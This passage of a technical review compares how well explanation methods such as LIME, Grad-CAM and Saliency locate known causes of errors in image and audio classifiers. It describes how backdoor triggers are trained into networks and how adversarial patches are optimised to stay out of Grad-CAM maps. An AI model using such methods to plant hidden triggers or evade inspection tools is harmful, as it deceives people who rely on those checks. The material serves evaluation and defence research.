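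This split could matter a great deal because bugs are fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to attacked pictures. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples built not to affect other networks kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the original label. LIME makes much larger changes when it hides segments. If hiding almost any part of a picture undoes the error, LIME is unlikely to identify which part contained the perturbation. Crawford and colleagues didn't test explainers, so this effect on LIME remains a prediction.

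Adversarial training also changes which perturbations succeed. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the adversarially trained network still classified 61.6% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinarily trained one. Crawford and colleagues estimate that manipulating the adversarially trained network's data features requires changes to individual pixels that are about four times as large. If the attack is strong enough to do this, the known cause is easier to see and less likely to be a quirk of one network.

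None of the three studies tested explainers on a network with adversarial training, which would be a good way to check how much the faintness of the change matters. If LIME still missed the changed segment there, faintness would be a less convincing explanation for the miss. The evaluator would have to choose the limit on the change carefully. More than a third of the successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs, so using the same limit for both kinds of network would compare different kinds of causes.

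An evaluator could also get fewer bugs while keeping the perturbations faint by training the classifier with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that still work well when changed slightly. At a perturbation limit of 3/255, this method reduced the share of bugs from 39.6% to 16.2% without changing the size of the perturbation needed to manipulate data features.

### What a missed segment says about the explainer

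When LIME misses the only changed segment, it fails to identify what changed the detector's answer, so its explanation misleads anyone who wants to know why the detector went wrong on this excerpt. This is a practical failure however LIME defines importance, but LIME may still be right about the effect of hiding segments.

An evaluator could hide each segment in turn, using LIME's own filler, to check separately which ones support the detector's answer. If hiding the segment LIME ranked first lowers the score most, the explanation was right about what supports the answer. If hiding the changed segment lowers it much more, the explanation was wrong even by LIME's own standard. A small difference wouldn't show that the explanation was wrong, because LIME's coefficients also depend on copies with several segments hidden. For the 52 excerpts with one changed segment, the check takes 1,040 runs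 of the detector in total, about an eighth of what a single LIME explanation uses.

Saliency measures the effect of small changes, so it needs a different check. An evaluator could make small changes to the segments with the highest and lowest saliency and compare how far the classifier's score moves.

If a faithful explanation has to identify what changed the classifier's answer, the counterexamples from Hoedt and colleagues disprove the claim that LIME can faithfully explain any classifier. If it only has to identify what supports the current answer, the changed segment isn't necessarily the right one, and the claim remains open until someone tests the segments by hiding them one by one.

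## Do other tests with a known cause reach the same verdict?

In other tests with a known cause, explainers also often miss that cause, but their ranking is different. Some of these tests alter the model instead of the input. Others use fake speech with a genuine counterpart, or recordings in which only a known section is fake.

### Training an error into the model

A backdoor is a response to a chosen pattern, the trigger, that someone trains into a model on purpose. They paste the trigger into some of the training pictures, label those pictures with a target class, and train the network on the mixture. The network then classifies ordinary pictures almost as well as before, but it outputs the target class whenever the trigger is present. A picture x with the trigger is

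x' = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ,

where Δ is the trigger pattern and the mask M is 1 where the trigger covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. M then serves as the answer key, because a sound explanation of the target class should mark the trigger.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven explainers this way. In one example, a network classified any picture with a yellow square as "tench", a fish. When they added the square to a picture of a harvester, the explanation map marked the hay.

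The test used 36 backdoored networks built from AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50. Half had one target class and a square grey-scale trigger that was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight target classes and triggers about 20 pixels wide that differed in texture, colour or shape. The trigger was either always in the bottom right corner or at a random position.

The explainers included Saliency, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Two others, occlusion and feature ablation, hide parts of the picture and record how much the output changes. Occlusion slides a patch across the picture, while feature ablation hides the squares of a fixed grid.

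Lin and colleagues drew the smallest rectangle around the edges of the marked area in each map, then used three measures:

- the Jaccard index of the rectangle and the trigger
- the share of pictures repaired, meaning that the network gives the right class again once clean pixels replace those in the rectangle
- the share of pixels that still differ from the clean picture after this repair.

Averaging their published figures over the 18 networks of each kind gives:

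| Explainer | Jaccard index, one target | Jaccard index, eight targets | Pictures repaired, one target | Pictures repaired, eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.34 | 82% | 97% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.51 | 58% | 87% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.44 | 71% | 82% |
| Saliency | 0.46 | 0.42 | 74% | 78% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.53 | 74% | 66% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.48 | 73% | 63% |
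| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.29 | 60% | 68% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that LIME is the only one of the seven explainers that uncovers the whole trigger. LIME repaired the most pictures, ranking first or joint first on 8 of the 18 networks with one target and 14 of the 18 with eight targets. But its Jaccard index was mediocre, and on the networks with eight targets only Grad-CAM's was lower.

LIME's rectangles were often too large. On ResNet-50 with triggers of different shapes in the corner, they repaired every picture, but their Jaccard index was only 0.17. If a rectangle contains all 400 pixels of a 20 × 20 trigger, an index of 0.17 means that it covers about 2,350 pixels, almost six times the trigger's area. Such a large rectangle can still pass the repair test, because the clean pixels differ from the ones they replace only inside the trigger. A rectangle around the whole picture would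 repair every picture that the network classifies correctly without the trigger. Still, 2,350 pixels are only about 5% of a picture of the usual 224 × 224 size, so LIME narrowed down the location considerably.

LIME's lead also depended on the size of the trigger. With one target class, LIME repaired 94% of the pictures when the trigger was 20 pixels wide but only 67% when it was 60 pixels wide. Saliency repaired about 75% at both sizes, so it beat LIME on the largest triggers. Occlusion did much worse when the trigger was placed at random, because its patches rarely lined up with the trigger.

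Some of these figures come from very few pictures, because Lin and colleagues sampled 100 for testing and used only those where the trigger worked. For VGG16 with triggers of different shapes at random positions, every repair rate is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that as few as four pictures were left.

### Four criteria for a benchmark

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, propose a stricter backdoor test called BackX. They first set out four criteria for a trustworthy benchmark:

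- Functional mapping invariance: the model must stay the same during the evaluation. Retraining a network after removing pixels violates this.
- Input distribution invariance: the test inputs must resemble the training data. Deletion tests violate this.
- Attribution verifiability: there must be a correct explanation to compare with.
- Metric sensitivity: the score must change when the explanation changes.

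The BackX paper gives its own benchmark 3.5 points out of 4 and other benchmarks between 2 and 3, though it acknowledges that BackX doesn't fully avoid unusual inputs. BackX is credited with meeting the first criterion because the model stays the same during the evaluation, but the evaluator has already changed the model to install the backdoor. The results therefore apply to the backdoored network, not the original one.

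Yang and colleagues make two objections to the test by Lin and colleagues. It doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change in the prediction, and it compares regions, which they consider too coarse a measure. (The second objection fits the Jaccard index better than the repair test, which resembles their own procedure.)

They try to avoid the first problem with very reliable backdoors. On CIFAR-10, a network without the backdoor assigned 0.8% of the pictures with the trigger to the target class, while the backdoored networks assigned at least 99.3% of them to it. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 94.3% to between 92.8% and 93.7%. These results are strong evidence that the trigger is enough to produce the target class, but they don't show that the network uses the whole trigger. If it uses only part, an explainer that correctly marks only that part would lose points for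 leaving out the rest.

### Putting the clean pixels back

BackX takes the pixels that an explainer ranks highest and restores their clean values. If S is 1 for these pixels and 0 for the others, the restored picture is

x̂ = x̃·(1 − S) + x·S,

where x is the clean picture and x̃ is the picture with the trigger. One measure is how often the network still outputs the target class, and lower is better. Another, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that the explainer marked.

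A third measure uses the network's raw class scores. For the target class t, the share of the trigger's effect that remains is

(f_t(x̂) − f_t(x)) / (f_t(x̃) − f_t(x)).

If the target class scores 2 on the clean picture, 10 with the trigger and 4 after the restoration, a quarter of the trigger's effect remains, since (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25. Yang and colleagues compute a similar fraction for the original class. If its score is 9 on the clean picture, 3 with the trigger and 6 after the restoration, the restoration recovers half of the loss. They combine the two fractions because an explanation derived from an adversarial attack might lower the target's score without raising the original class's score.

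The label-flip rate tests whether the marked part of the change is sufficient for the error, while BackX tests whether it is necessary.

Whether adding or removing the marked part is the harder test depends on how strong the cause is. If either half of a trigger is enough to produce the target class, an explainer that marks only one half passes when the evaluator adds that half and fails when the evaluator removes it, because the other half still produces that class. Lin and colleagues saw this on AlexNet, where a rectangle matched a small trigger almost perfectly but the few remaining trigger pixels still caused the error. Adding is the harder test when an adversarial perturbation barely crosses the threshold, because adding a small part of it rarely causes the error, while removing a small part often restores the right answer. Tests with triggers mostly use removal and tests with adversarial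 perturbations mostly use addition, so each mostly uses the harder procedure for its kind of cause.

Removing the marked part can still be too easy a test if the trigger is weak. Yang and colleagues also used invisible triggers that differ from picture to picture. On ImageNet, restoring random pixels undid these triggers so easily that the researchers left the dataset out of that test.

### The order of the explainers in BackX

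Yang and colleagues compared nine explainers on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a German traffic sign dataset. Two were based on Grad-CAM or a similar method. Three used gradients directly: Saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM. The other four were versions of Integrated Gradients with different baselines.

With visible triggers, the gradient and integration methods generally did better than the two Grad-CAM-like ones. The gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10 and the integration methods did best on traffic signs. The integration methods also varied less between datasets. SmoothGrad and AGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients that uses adversarial examples as baselines, were the best at finding important pixels, but AGI was unstable because it picks the classes for those examples at random. All nine explainers were better at lowering the target class's score than at restoring the original class.

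In BackX, as in the adversarial test by Hoedt and colleagues, gradient explainers did better when the evaluator took absolute values. Smoothing also improved on plain Saliency, as it did on the newer networks in Hoedt and colleagues' test. Like Lin and colleagues, BackX found that Guided Grad-CAM locates triggers better than Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse because they come from a small internal layer.

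BackX can't confirm LIME's success because Yang and colleagues left out LIME and SHAP, which they considered unreliable and slow to compute. They also used the same benchmark to choose settings for each family of explainers, such as whether to explain raw scores or probabilities. The ranking therefore compares the families at settings that suit them, and may differ at default settings.

### An edge detector as the baseline

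In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared explainers with an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using the network. They installed backdoors in the networks ResNet-50 and VGG-19. One trigger, a smiley emoji, made ResNet-50 classify 95.8% of the pictures containing it as "bullfrog".

The patches were 64 pixels wide and covered about 8% of each 224 × 224 pixel picture. Casper and colleagues blurred their edges so that the network couldn't just learn to respond to a sharp border. They then ran 16 explainers from Captum on pictures with a trigger and computed how strongly each map correlated with the patch's outline. Most of the explainers did little better than the edge detector, if at all.

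This baseline is harder to beat than random pixels, because a pasted emoji has conspicuous outlines. It is also a sensible minimum, because users learn little about the network from an explanation that locates the cause no better than the outlines in the picture. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report this comparison, so their rankings show which explainers did better, but not how many were useful.

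Explainers may still be good enough for the coarser task of detecting backdoored networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes using attribution maps for this, because backdoored networks tend to give a trigger disproportionate importance. A map can show that importance is concentrated in one area without matching the trigger's outline. But according to the report, triggers usually don't stand out in the maps of networks that detect objects or divide images into regions.

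### The same networks in both kinds of test

Hoedt and colleagues tested AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50 with adversarial examples, and Lin and colleagues tested the same three designs with backdoors. The table shows the label-flip rates with three superpixels, followed by the average share of pictures repaired on networks with one target class:

| Network | Test | LIME | Saliency | Guided Backpropagation |
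|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | adversarial | 69% | 58% | 60% |
| AlexNet | backdoor | 79% | 87% | 72% |
| VGG16 | adversarial | 55% | 41% | 49% |
| VGG16 | backdoor | 81% | 68% | 70% |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 45% | 27% | 36% |
| ResNet-50 | backdoor | 85% | 67% | 78% |

The two tests rank the explanation methods in the same order on VGG16 and ResNet-50, with LIME first and Saliency last. On AlexNet, Saliency moves from last place in one test to first in the other. The percentages aren't comparable between tests, since one test adds part of the change and the other removes it.

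The agreement on LIME is also weaker than it looks, because LIME may have scored well in both tests partly by marking more of the picture than the other explainers did.

### Genuine speech and its resynthesised copy

For sound, *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations* (Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used genuine recordings that a vocoder had turned into fakes, rather than attacks or backdoors. A vocoder is a program that produces a waveform from a spectrogram or a similar representation, and many voice generators use one. Each fake has the same speaker, words and timing as its original, so it differs only in the traces the vocoder left.

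Their answer key is the part of the spectrogram with the largest relative difference. They blur both spectrograms slightly with a filter G and compute, for each cell,

|G(fake) − G(real)| / |G(real)|.

The 5% of cells with the highest values count as correct. The researchers tested three explainers on a detector built on wav2vec 2.0: DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. For comparison, they trained two diffusion models, which turn random noise into an output step by step, to predict the answer key. One received the detector's internal values and the other received only the fake spectrogram.

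The Jaccard index, in percent, on two collections of speech was:

| Method | VocV4 | LibriSeVoc |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| AttnLRP | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Diffusion model with the detector's internal values | 31.2 | 36.3 |
| Diffusion model with the spectrogram only | 40.5 | 36.1 |

Two random selections of 5% of the cells would have an index of about 2.6%, so the three ordinary explainers scored close to chance. AttnLRP scored this low even though the researchers had chosen its settings to match the answer key as well as possible. In one example, two vocoders left very different traces in copies of the same recording, but each explainer produced similar maps for both copies. The researchers suspect that the explainers marked features of the speech rather than traces of the vocoder.

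But the answer key shows where the vocoder changed the sound most, not what the detector relied on. A vocoder changes much more than 5% of the spectrogram, and the detector may respond to a smaller difference elsewhere. Praher and colleagues rejected the size of a perturbation as an answer key for the same reason. The diffusion model that had no access to the detector scored best on VocV4 and almost as well as the other on LibriSeVoc, so a high score requires no information about the detector.

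The researchers also tested the maps on the detector by keeping the fake sound where a map marked it and using the genuine recording everywhere else, much as the label-flip rate does. On VocV4, the detector gave the same answer as for the full fake in 31% of cases with the diffusion model's maps and in 3% to 8% with the other explainers' maps. This supports the researchers' view that the detector uses the marked traces on VocV4, but the diffusion model's advantage didn't carry over to LibriSeVoc, where GradientSHAP was slightly ahead, with 12% against 10%.

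### Recordings that are only partly fake

*An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) introduced PartialSpoof, a database of recordings that contain both genuine and fake speech. Labels show which segments are fake, so an evaluator can check whether an explainer marks those segments when a detector classifies the recording as fake.

Grinberg and colleagues used these recordings in their earlier study, where only GradientSHAP favoured the genuine parts. The other explainers favoured the fake parts only slightly:

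| Explainer | Share of importance in fake parts | Share of highest values in fake parts |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 42% | 43% |
| GradientSHAP | 40% | 40% |
| DeepSHAP | 45% | 44% |
| GATR | 44% | 51% |

GATR, the study's own method, combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients. These figures can only be judged against the share of the speech that was fake, which the study doesn't report but which can be estimated from its importance scores. On a scale where 0 is the average over all the recordings, GATR gave the fake parts +1.000 and the genuine parts −0.703. These values must cancel out when weighted by duration, which happens only if about 41% of the speech was fake. A map unrelated to the fakes would therefore have about 41% of its importance there, and only GATR's 51% is clearly higher.

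The low scores may not mean the explainers are wrong, because a detector can rely on the joins between genuine and fake speech instead of the fake speech itself. *WeDefense* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting fake audio, applied Grad-CAM to a detector on PartialSpoof. The joins had the highest importance, as in earlier research. If that detector does rely on the joins, an explainer that marks them is right about the detector but still scores low.

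The correct answer can also differ between detectors. *Localizing Speech Deepfakes Beyond Transitions via Segment-Aware Learning* (2026) trained a detector to focus on the inside of a fake segment. In one example, its Grad-CAM map stayed strong throughout the fake speech, while a conventional detector's map was concentrated at the boundary.

Both papers use Grad-CAM to identify what a detector relies on, so their results can't show whether Grad-CAM is right. Joining two pieces of genuine speech would be a more independent check. If the detector classifies the joined clip as fake, it responds to joins, and the evaluator should count them as the cause.

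When an entire recording is fake, an explanation can't be checked against the location of a fake section. *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) instead had people rate 600 sampled written explanations from 1 to 5, partly on whether they correctly identified the abnormal part of the sound. The participants were told that every recording was fake. These ratings show whether an explanation matches what people hear, which may not be what the detector used.

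### Changing the input or changing the model

An adversarial test examines the model people would use in practice, but with an unusual input that still contains most of the evidence for the original answer. A backdoor test has a clearer cause, because the network gives the target class for nearly every picture with the trigger and for hardly any without it. But the results apply to a model that someone altered for the test.

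It is unclear how much the alteration affects explanations. Yang and colleagues mention research that found unusual patterns in the hidden layers of backdoored networks, but they leave this question to future work. High accuracy on clean pictures doesn't show that the effect is small, because a network can reach the same answers in different ways.

Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn the link between a trigger and its target class particularly strongly. Missing a trigger is therefore more worrying than missing a faint perturbation, and finding a trigger is less impressive. This applies less to some explainers than to others. Saliency can miss a strong trigger if the output has levelled off, and Lin and colleagues found that on VGG16 it marked only the edges of large triggers.

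BackX also gives some evidence on whether explainers miss adversarial changes because the changes are faint. Yang and colleagues varied the trigger from barely visible to opaque, and the explainers didn't find more of its pixels when it was easier to see. So explainers can find a faint cause as well as a visible one, at least when the network has learned to respond to it. The result may not apply to LIME, which BackX didn't include, or to adversarial perturbations, which the network never saw in training.

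An evaluator could distinguish these possibilities by running both tests on one backdoored network. The adversarial perturbation would be confined to the area the trigger would cover, and it would have the same target class. If an explainer found the trigger but missed the perturbation, the difference could not be due to the network or to the size or position of the changed region.

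## Can an input be built so that the explanation misses its cause?

An input can be built so that the explanation misses the cause of the classifier's answer, at least when the explainer is Grad-CAM. The perturbations and backdoor triggers in the earlier tests only had to change the answer. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, built patches that change the answer without showing up in the explanation. Other researchers have altered inputs to change the explanation but not the answer. Those experiments test whether an explanation is stable, not whether it is correct.

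### How Grad-CAM builds its map

The last convolutional layer of an image network outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each shows where in the picture the network found a certain pattern. In VGG networks these grids have 14 × 14 cells. As Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe it, the explainer gives each feature map A_k a weight for class c, which is the average slope of the class score S_c over the cells of that map:

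α_k = average of ∂S_c/∂A_k.

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative results to zero:

map = max(0, Σ α_k·A_k).

Suppose one feature map responds to fur and another to stitched seams, and their weights for "soccer ball" are −0.2 and 0.5. A cell with 3 for fur and 1 for seams gets −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, which becomes 0. A cell with 0 for fur and 4 for seams gets 2. Software then enlarges the 14 × 14 grid to the size of the picture, so the resulting map is blurry.

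Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the network than earlier methods and robust to adversarial images. Subramanya and colleagues chose Grad-CAM because it is one of the best-known explainers and did well in the random-weights test by Adebayo and colleagues.

### A patch that stays out of the map

An adversarial patch is visible to people but leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) showed that such patches can work in any scene, even when printed and photographed. They make the classifier ignore the other objects. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reproduces their best-known example, in which a network classifies a picture of a banana as "toaster" when the patch is added.

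Subramanya and colleagues put a patch of 64 × 64 pixels in a corner of each picture, where it would rarely cover the main object. The patch took up 8.2% of the picture. For three of the four networks they tested, the target was a random wrong class. They compared ordinary patches, optimised only to produce the target class, with patches also optimised to keep Grad-CAM's values low inside the patch. They measured the share of each map that lay inside the patch, as Gu and colleagues later did with Saliency. For a perfectly even map, that share would be 8.2%.

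| Network | Ordinary patch: target reached | Ordinary patch: share of map | Patch also aimed at the map: target reached | Patch also aimed at the map: share of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | 94.3% | 37.9% | 94.7% | 3.2% |

The VGG19 figures come from all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and those for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 from 5,000 of them. GAIN is a version of VGG19 whose training included object outlines so that its Grad-CAM maps would fit objects better, but this extra training didn't protect it. The target for GAIN was the least likely class according to its own output.

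On VGG19, the patches aimed at the map missed their target class in about 22% of the pictures. These failures don't explain why the patches contained so little of the map. Even if the failed patches contained none of it, the successful ones contained at most 6.8/0.779 = 8.7% on average, barely more than their share of the picture's area.

A map with a hole in one corner might make someone suspicious, so the researchers also made patches that push the map towards the opposite corner, which gave a more even picture. These patches contained 15.0% of the map, compared with 77.0% for an ordinary patch, and made the classifier choose the target class in 83.5% of cases.

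Grad-CAM can miss a strong and visible cause even when nobody has tried to hide it. In another experiment on GAIN, the researchers made an ordinary patch, not designed to evade Grad-CAM, for each of 20 classes and tested it on pictures they hadn't used to make it. For 17 of the classes, the patch contained between 47% and 98% of the map. But the patch for "bus" reached its target in 92.6% of pictures and contained 0.0% of the map, and the patch for "plant" reached its target in 98.7% and contained 1.1%. This evidence comes from only a handful of patches on one unusual network.

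### Does this show that Grad-CAM is wrong?

Subramanya and colleagues argue that a reliable explainer should mark at least part of the patch. The attacker changed nothing outside the patch, so the cause of the wrong answer must be inside it.

The argument is stronger for a patch than for a faint perturbation. When a perturbation is faint, most of the support for the wrong answer can come from parts of the input it didn't change. A picture of a bulldog normally contains very little evidence for a random class such as "soccer ball", so nearly all the support should come from the patch.

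However, Grad-CAM explains the score of one class, while the answer depends on which class has the highest score. A patch can therefore win in two ways, as these invented scores show:

| | "soccer ball" | "French bulldog" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 5 | 12 |
| With patch A | 15 | 12 |
| With patch B | 7 | 3 |

Both patches change the answer to "soccer ball". Patch A adds 10 to the score for "soccer ball", while patch B adds only 2 and works mostly by lowering the score for "French bulldog". A map for "soccer ball" that lies mostly outside patch B could be right about that score but would mislead anyone who wants to know why the network didn't answer "French bulldog". The researchers' cross-entropy loss rewards both raising the target score and lowering the others, so some of their patches may have worked like patch B.

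Grad-CAM may also introduce errors when it enlarges the last layer's grid to the size of the picture. Each cell in the grid depends on a much larger area of the picture than the square Grad-CAM assigns to it, so a patch in the corner can change cells that Grad-CAM draws over the middle. The map would then mislead users even if it correctly showed which cells mattered, because people read it as showing which parts of the picture mattered.

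Occlusion doesn't have this second problem, because it hides parts of the picture itself. On GAIN, its maps had 80.4% of their importance inside ordinary patches and 31.6% inside the patches aimed at Grad-CAM. Subramanya and colleagues describe the drop as a sign that their attack carries over to another explainer, but it does so only in part, because 31.6% is still almost four times what an even map would have. They hadn't optimised these patches against occlusion, so a patch that targets it directly might lower the share further.

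Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, propose a version of Grad-CAM that takes the whole decision into account by contrasting classes. In principle, it could reveal a patch that works by lowering a competing class's score. They developed it against a different threat, in which someone trains the network to produce misleading maps without changing its answers. They report that their version resists this attack and otherwise matches ordinary Grad-CAM.

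### Changes spread over the whole picture

Subramanya and colleagues also ran attacks that could change every pixel slightly. This time they explained the original class and measured the overlap between the maps for the clean and attacked pictures, where 1 means identical maps. The overlap was 0.77 after an ordinary PGD attack and 0.64 when the attack also targeted the map. A box drawn around the brightest part of the map failed to locate the object in 66.7% of clean pictures, 67.7% after PGD, and 76.0% after the attack that also targeted the map.

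The paper includes these results for completeness, with the caveat that they don't necessarily show that Grad-CAM is wrong. If the attack can change every pixel, no part of the picture can be ruled out as a cause, because the perturbation wherever the map moves may have become a new cause of the network's answer. The patch leaves more than 90% of the picture unchanged, so a map that highlights the unchanged area can be wrong.

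### When the answer stays and the map moves

The best-known attack on explanations changes the explanation but leaves the classifier's answer the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, made hard-to-see changes to 512 ImageNet pictures that a network had classified correctly. The network's confidence stayed about the same, but the maps from Saliency, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, changed a lot. In one picture of a trailer truck, the attack moved the importance to a cloud above the truck. The maps from Integrated Gradients were the hardest of the three to change.

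Even random noise changed the explanations a lot. When the researchers randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 on average.

It is tempting to conclude that the explainers are unreliable, but a simple function shows why this doesn't follow. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂).

| Input | Output | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ |
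|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| (1.00, 1.01) | 1.01 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs and outputs are almost the same in both cases, but Saliency gives all the importance to x₁ in one and to x₂ in the other. Both explanations are correct, because the function switches from one feature to the other.

Ghorbani and colleagues make this point about their own results. Saliency correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both pictures, and the maps differ because the network is fragile. For a small change δ they approximate the movement of the map as

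∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ H·δ,

where the matrix H contains the second derivatives of the score S, which measure how quickly each slope changes. In a linear classifier H is zero, so the Saliency map can't move. The more sharply a network's output bends, the more a small change can move the map.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested directly whether a model's reasons can change while its answer stays the same. They couldn't use an explainer to find out, since the reliability of explainers was in dispute, so they built a language model in two parts. One part selects about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and the other decides from those words alone whether the sentence is positive or negative.

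They then replaced some words with others of similar meaning, searching for versions that kept the model's answer but changed its selection as much as possible. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had a version in which the model selected entirely different words, not counting synonyms as different, and with 20% replaced, 50.5% did. An explainer that gave the same map for both versions of such a sentence would be wrong about at least one of them.

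These figures come from a search for the worst case in one small text model, so they don't show how often this happens in image or audio networks. But Ju and colleagues also argue that, for any classifier with two classes, getting the same answer is weak evidence that the model's reasons haven't changed, because a model that answered at random would give the same answer half the time.

### Moving the maps of music detectors

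The newest such test on audio uses classifiers with only two classes. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, took 100 recordings from SONICS, a collection for training detectors of synthetic songs. They tested Grad-CAM and LRP on three networks: the convolutional network VGGish, the transformer AST, and SpecTTTra, an attention-based network introduced with SONICS. They compared three attacks, one of which accounts for the limits of human hearing.

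Their score for each recording is

(1 − (C + T)/2)·Q,

where C is the similarity between the old and the new map, T is the overlap between their most important parts, and Q is the sound quality on a scale from 0 to 1. If the detector's answer changes, the score is zero. A high score therefore means that the map moved a lot, the answer stayed and the recording still sounds good. They ranked the nine combinations of network and attack by this score, with low ranks for the maps that were easiest to move.

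Six standard programs estimated the sound quality. The table shows three of these estimates for the attack based on hearing, and each network's mean rank over all the attacks:

| Network | PESQ (best 4.5) | ViSQOL (best 5) | PEAQ (best 0, worst −4) | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 4.06 | 4.64 | −2.00 | 3.00 |
| VGGish | 4.43 | 4.89 | −0.41 | 4.17 |
| SpecTTTra | 3.77 | 4.15 | −2.55 | 7.83 |

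The maps for SpecTTTra were clearly the hardest to move. Those for AST were the easiest, but this result is less certain because AST and VGGish were only about one rank apart and VGGish's ranks had a standard deviation of 0.95. Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that attention-based networks are more vulnerable than convolutional ones, because the maps for attention-based networks shifted in a more consistent direction. The ranking doesn't support this as a general rule, since the most and least resistant networks both use attention.

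The paper describes the changes as inaudible, but by the PEAQ measure they were close to inaudible only for VGGish. On the PEAQ scale, −1 means that listeners can hear a difference but don't find it annoying, and −2 means that they find it slightly annoying. The ordinary PGD attack clearly damaged the sound, with PESQ values of about 2.8, and the attack based on hearing did much better. These quality estimates all come from software, so a listening test would be needed to establish whether people can hear the changes.

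The type of music mattered too. The ten recordings whose maps moved most were dense and had a lot of energy at high frequencies, like rock and electronic music. The ten whose maps moved least had silences and large differences in loudness, like classical and acoustic music. Small changes are harder to hear in loud, busy music than in quiet passages.

Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that it is premature to rely on such maps to judge whether an audio detector is trustworthy. That is reasonable advice where someone may tamper with the recordings. But the experiment doesn't show that Grad-CAM or LRP described the detectors wrongly. They suggest that the attacks shift the network's attention away from the parts of the sound that matter. If so, the detector is relying on different parts of the sound, and a faithful map should change too.

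### Separating the explainer from the network

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual stability measures fail to separate weaknesses of the explainer from those of the network. The network may process two pictures very differently even if they look alike to a person. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered copies of a picture, and noise of 0.06 made it misclassify 85%.

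They therefore count an altered picture x̃ as similar to the original x only if the raw score of the predicted class, F_y, is also similar:

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ.

An image generator is trained for each original to produce such pictures. The explainer g is then scored by the average distance between its maps, ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖, where x is the original and x̃ is a generated picture. A lower value means a more stable explainer.

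To test the measure, they trained a good and a poor network on each of three collections (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays). The poor networks made only one or two passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, the good network was right 83.9% of the time and the poor one 56.9%. An older stability measure ranked the explainers differently for the good and the poor network. On CIFAR-10, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good network and fourth for the poor one. On the X-rays, it ranked Guided Backpropagation third for the good network and last for the poor one. In each collection, the new measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both networks.

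This supports the claim that the new measure depends less on how well the network was trained. It doesn't show that the order is right, because an explainer that gave every picture the same map would score a perfect zero on any network.

The similarity condition is also weaker than it sounds. In their examples, Kiourti and colleagues allow the raw score to differ by up to 5, which would change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, if the other scores stayed the same. Even a strict limit wouldn't guarantee that the network has the same reasons for both pictures, as the function max(x₁, x₂) shows. It would be better to run stability tests on adversarially trained networks, as Ju and colleagues suggest, because the reasoning of such networks should change less when the input changes slightly.

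Kiourti and colleagues also compared stability with fidelity, meaning how well a map predicts the drop in the score when the evaluator replaces random sets of pixels. (This isn't LIME's fidelity score.) SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients was among the less stable ones and had higher fidelity. The fidelity test replaced half the pixels of each digit, so it produced unnatural pictures, as such tests often do, but the result is still a reason not to choose an explainer for its stability alone.

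### What attacks on explainers add

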